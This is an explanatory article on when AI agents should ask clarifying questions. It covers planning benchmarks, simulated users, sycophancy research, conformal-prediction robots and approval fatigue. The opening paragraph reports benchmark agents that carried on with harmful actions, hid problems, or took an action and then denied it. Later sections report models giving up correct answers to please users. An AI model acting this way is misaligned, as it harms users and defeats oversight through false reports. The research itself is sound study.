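In about 18 percent of the cases where they should have held back, the agents did no harm but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 20 percent they carried on. In another 2.6 percent they took the action and then claimed they hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer \$5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

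### Questions that would change the plan

An agent that asks questions can still ask about the wrong things. *From Questions to Decisions* measures this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and outdated records. An operator knows what has changed that day and answers the agent's questions.

For each hidden fact $h$, a solver computes how much the agent could lose by not knowing it:

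$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{without } h),\; \ell(x;\text{with } h)\}$$

Here $x$ is a plan and $\ell$ is its loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. The agent picks the plan with the lowest loss in its worse case. If one plan is best whether or not $h$ is true, $\Delta_h$ is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. Unlike the value of information, this measure doesn't require probabilities, but it ignores how likely $h$ is to be true.

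Some bad news isn't worth asking about because it wouldn't change what the agent should do. In one task, a sweet factory can make \$2,800 today. It could have made \$3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, or \$5,110 if maltose were still at its recorded price. The new glucose price lowers the profit of the best blend but doesn't change which blend is best, so an agent that knows everything else gains nothing by learning it. The new maltose price changes which blend is best, so learning it can help the agent choose.

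Many of the facts that matter are paired with another that sounds just as important but makes no difference. In a task with two minibuses, requiring the first to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40 changes the best routes, but requiring the second to be back by 10:40 does not.

The researchers tested four models in November 2026, first with the facts hidden and then with all of them supplied at the start.

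| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Loss, facts hidden | Loss, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the models were given the facts, only 5 to 28 percent of their plans were impossible, so their main problem was finding out what they needed to know. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the plan and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. They did only slightly better than an agent that picked its questions blindly, which would uncover both equally often.

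Even this small preference disappeared on the larger tasks. In the main group of 17 large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

In this test, the operator may answer only questions about a specific thing. If the agent asks "Any other constraints?", the operator won't answer, though that would often be a sensible first question to a real dispatcher. The rule is necessary because the operator would otherwise hand over the whole list, but these figures probably understate what an agent could learn from a cooperative person.

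### Simulated users who help too much

Most tests of this kind use a language model as the user, because people are slow and expensive. Ask2Decide compared human and simulated operators on 22 of its tasks. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The same tasks were then run with an ordinary simulated operator.

The people wrote shorter replies. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated operator left that fact out only 7 percent of the time.

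If a simulated user explains every mistake, an agent can submit a careless plan, wait for the correction and finish with a good score without asking anything. Even a rejection with no explanation helps a good deal. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. The first plan is therefore much better evidence of how well an agent asks questions than the last one.

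The simulation made the agent's first plans look worse, though. They were impossible in 48.5 percent of runs with the simulated operator and 32.9 percent of sessions with people, who mentioned slightly more facts per reply. After revisions, the figures were 6.1 and 7.6 percent. So a designer can't predict how an agent will do with people by subtracting a few points from its simulated result.

The team used the recorded sessions to build a better simulator. It first picks a type of reaction, such as rejecting without explanation, based on how often people reacted that way. It then selects the facts to mention and writes the reply. The new simulator left out the correcting fact 48 percent of the time, and across 11 measures its replies were about twice as close to people's as the ordinary simulator's were. It also played the operator in the four-model comparison.

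The participants had notes listing the day's facts and saw a check of each plan, so they stood in for an expert who knows the answer but may forget to mention it. Very few tests cover an owner who doesn't know what is in the box and honestly replies "I don't know". In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), the simulated user has a difficult personality but always answers with the true question in view. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that existing simulators don't model what a user knows, and adds a simulated user whose knowledge changes during the conversation. It fills only part of the gap, because it uses this user to test explanations, such as answers to a medical question. The inattentive users in the REVOIR experiments came closest to an owner who doesn't know, but they forgot at random and could answer a moment later.

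### When the user hedges

A user may offer an opinion while doubting it, as in "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure." Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of the truth, has included such hedged guesses since its early days. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) added similar guesses to factual questions and found that a wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent, even though the user had said they weren't sure. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found that prompts expressing certainty led to less accurate answers than prompts expressing doubt.

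A model shouldn't ignore the user's guess. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's belief can count as evidence, and Bayes' rule then gives how much the model's confidence should change. For example, suppose a model is 90 percent sure of one answer and the user leans towards the only other option. If people who hedge like this are right 60 percent of the time, the model's confidence in its answer should drop to 86 percent. If this user is right 95 percent of the time, it should drop to 32 percent, and the model should switch to the user's answer.

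*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) directly measured how far a suggested answer moves a model, using 13 versions of small open models from the Llama, Tülu, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. Here, the lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one, in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

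If a user's push lowers the log-odds of a model's answer by 1.5 in a choice between two options, a model that was 90 percent sure drops to 67 percent and keeps its answer, while one that was 75 percent sure drops to 40 percent and switches. Counting only switches would make the first model look more independent, although the user influenced both equally.

Firmer wording generally had more influence on the models, so "I insist" moved them more than "I think the answer might be". But a large part of the effect didn't depend on anyone's opinion, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing and still had between a third and three quarters of the effect of the user's insistence. Models also moved towards a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and further training for conversation only slightly reduced the influence of such a source.

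Models followed the same mild sentence far more often when it came after they had answered. The models trained for conversation followed "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they had got right when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply to their answer. Most gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as ones they had barely preferred, so they weren't weighing the user's opinion as evidence. Qwen2.5 was an exception and kept most of its firmest answers.

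Larger models also respond more to confident users, at least on matters of opinion. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) compared how often a model took a position when the user leaned towards it and when the user leaned away. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 4B in April 2026. The difference was generally larger when the user said "I'm certain" than "I think maybe", although Haiku moved away from confident users on debate questions. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute likewise found that models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions.

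Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found what looks like the opposite. The October 2026 version covers 106 models and 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The table shows how often the models said yes, averaged over both options.

| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
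| The same, with both names given | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With the first wording, 103 of the 106 models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". This is partly because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a model can say yes to that for both names. But the word "right?" itself also seems to make many newer models less likely to agree. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 models. Since a firm statement still makes them more likely to agree, Parikh doubts that their response to "right?" reflects good judgement.

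These results suggest that hedging gives a user little protection from flattery, and sometimes none. If the owner shows an assistant a photo of the box and types "It's rubbish, maybe?", the assistant may well agree because of her wording. She then feels surer, although its agreement gives her no new information about the box.

The models in these three experiments had to answer with a letter, a single word or yes or no, so they couldn't give the most useful reply, which was to ask the user what the guess was based on. How often current models ask this when they can is an open question.

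Bhalla and Gligorić reduced the influence by giving the model ten worked examples and having it consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, which had uneven results and made some models worse. On debate questions with a very confident user, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model took a position 25 times as often when the user favoured it, and 0.02 means the user's view made almost no difference.

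### Getting models to ask

An agent can't decide whether to ask from a single confidence score. The score may be low because forty shirts all fit the request, or because the user never mentioned a size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent write down two numbers before each step. One is its doubt about the request, from 0 (the request is complete) to 1 (critical details are missing), and the other is its confidence in the next action. If its doubt about the request reaches 0.5, the agent must ask.

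The June 2026 tests removed details from half of the tasks in an online shop and a simulated household, so that a request might become "put a mug somewhere". The score was F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. Averaged over GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, F1 in the household was 73 percent higher with the two numbers than with a single confidence score, and 36 percent higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on.

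Even with this method, GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests in the shop, and nearly three quarters of its questions were about complete ones. The effect of the threshold also depended on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. The extra self-assessment also seems to distract agents from the task. Across all the benchmarks, they completed 27.0 percent of tasks with the two numbers and 28.6 percent with the simplest single score.

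Training can address the cause that Su and Cardie suspect. Raters who see only the model's next message often prefer an answer over a clarifying question, because the benefit of asking comes later. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi therefore simulated the later turns. For each possible meaning of an ambiguous question, a simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. They credited the clarifying question if the answers suited the different users. Training on these preferences improved the final answers by 5 percent in F1 over the usual method and made the model 3 percent more accurate at judging when to ask.

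*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, similarly uses simulated later turns for longer work such as writing a document. In a study with 201 people, it increased user satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time users spent by 10.4 percent. This is better evidence than most in this area because it comes from real people with work to do.

Deng and colleagues found that whether asking questions helped their agent depended on how they rewarded the questions. The agent completed 15.4 percent of its tasks without asking questions, 17.8 percent when they rewarded information gain, and 13.2 percent when they rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good.

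They also had to make the simulated customer less helpful during training. If a vague question gets the customer to reveal the whole goal, the model earns its reward without learning to ask anything specific. The Ask2Decide results suggest this is a realistic worry, since ordinary simulated users volunteer more information after a mistake than people do.

All of these methods train or prompt a model to ask someone who has the answer. In Matsnev's tests, for example, an agent that asked about an incomplete request immediately received the full version. Training this way doesn't reward a model for learning when a second question is pointless.

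### Robots with a statistical guarantee

Robots that plan with a language model also have trouble with unclear requests. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method with a guarantee on how often the robot will go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

The language model writes a short list of possible next actions and gives each a probability. These probabilities aren't trustworthy by themselves, since a model can give 90 percent to options that are right half the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score, however badly calibrated:

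1. Before using the robot, the designers collect $N$ example situations and mark the right action in each.
2. They record the probability $p$ that the model gave to each right action.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$ and set a cut-off so low that nearly all the right actions are above it.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. If one option is left, it acts. If there are several, it asks the person to choose.

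With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 percent, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to a right action. The reason is simple. If the new situation is the same kind as the other 99, its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90 percent chance that it reaches the cut-off. In general,

$$P(\text{right action is among the options kept}) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

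Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. For a flattened carton, the model gives "skip" 0.93, so the robot acts. For the unlabelled box, it gives "skip" 0.55, "keep" 0.30 and "donate" 0.10, so the robot asks whether to throw the box out or keep it. With a poor model, the cut-off is low and the robot asks many questions, but the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, so examples from a tidy kitchen don't extend it to a garage full of chemicals. It also holds only on average across situations. A robot that is always right about cartons but often wrong about family letters can meet a 90 percent target, because the method counts a mistake about a letter the same as a mistake about a carton.

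It also assumes that the person picks the right action when the robot offers it. If the robot asks in 30 percent of situations and its owner picks wrongly in a quarter of those, the guaranteed success rate falls from 90 to 82.5 percent. The method doesn't specify what the robot should do if she answers "I'm not sure". The designers could add "look inside first" to the list of actions, so that an owner who has forgotten the contents has a correct option to choose.

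A robot can meet the target by asking constantly, so later work has tried to reduce questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac have the model look up similar past cases, with explanations of what the person wanted and why a plan was safe, before it scores its options. Combined with conformal prediction, this kept the guarantee and reduced unnecessary questions. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change across language-model research, where uncertainty used to be a score attached to a finished answer and systems now increasingly use it to decide what to do next.

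### What developers ask for, and how much people can take

The companies that build these assistants want them to ask questions, but sparingly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to ask when something is truly ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste hours, it suggests leaving a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to see and undo. It says the best time to stop for confirmation is just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends acting on a plausible reading and stating the assumptions, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious.

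Both approaches are close to the value-of-information rule, since they weigh the harm of a mistake against the bother of a question. But the agents in AgentAbstain, which included models from both companies, held back about as often when their actions would change nothing as when they would change something. Written rules evidently don't ensure that models weigh harm in this way.

Agents do ask questions in everyday use. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is more encouraging than the benchmarks, but the figures can't show how many questions were worth asking or how many the agent should have asked but didn't.

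The same study found that new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, probably because many of them had switched from approving each step to supervising the agent as it worked.

Asking too many questions can make an agent worse at its task, as well as tiresome. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on how many questions an agent could ask, its success rate rose from about 15 percent to just over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They think the extra conversation distracted the agent.

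Requests for approval also cause approval fatigue, in which people who see a great many requests stop reading them. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, two of them harmful. If it asks about every action, a tired user might catch 30 percent of the harmful ones, or 0.6 a day. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, and these include 80 percent of the harmful actions, an attentive user who catches 90 percent of those will stop 1.44 a day, more than twice as many.

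A click on "approve" from someone who approves everything is also no evidence of informed consent, because she would have clicked it either way. An agent that treats it as informed consent makes the same error as a robot that treats a person's guess as a firm yes.

Some approvals become unnecessary if the agent can't do much damage. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to certain folders and network connections had reduced its requests for permission by 84 percent in internal use.
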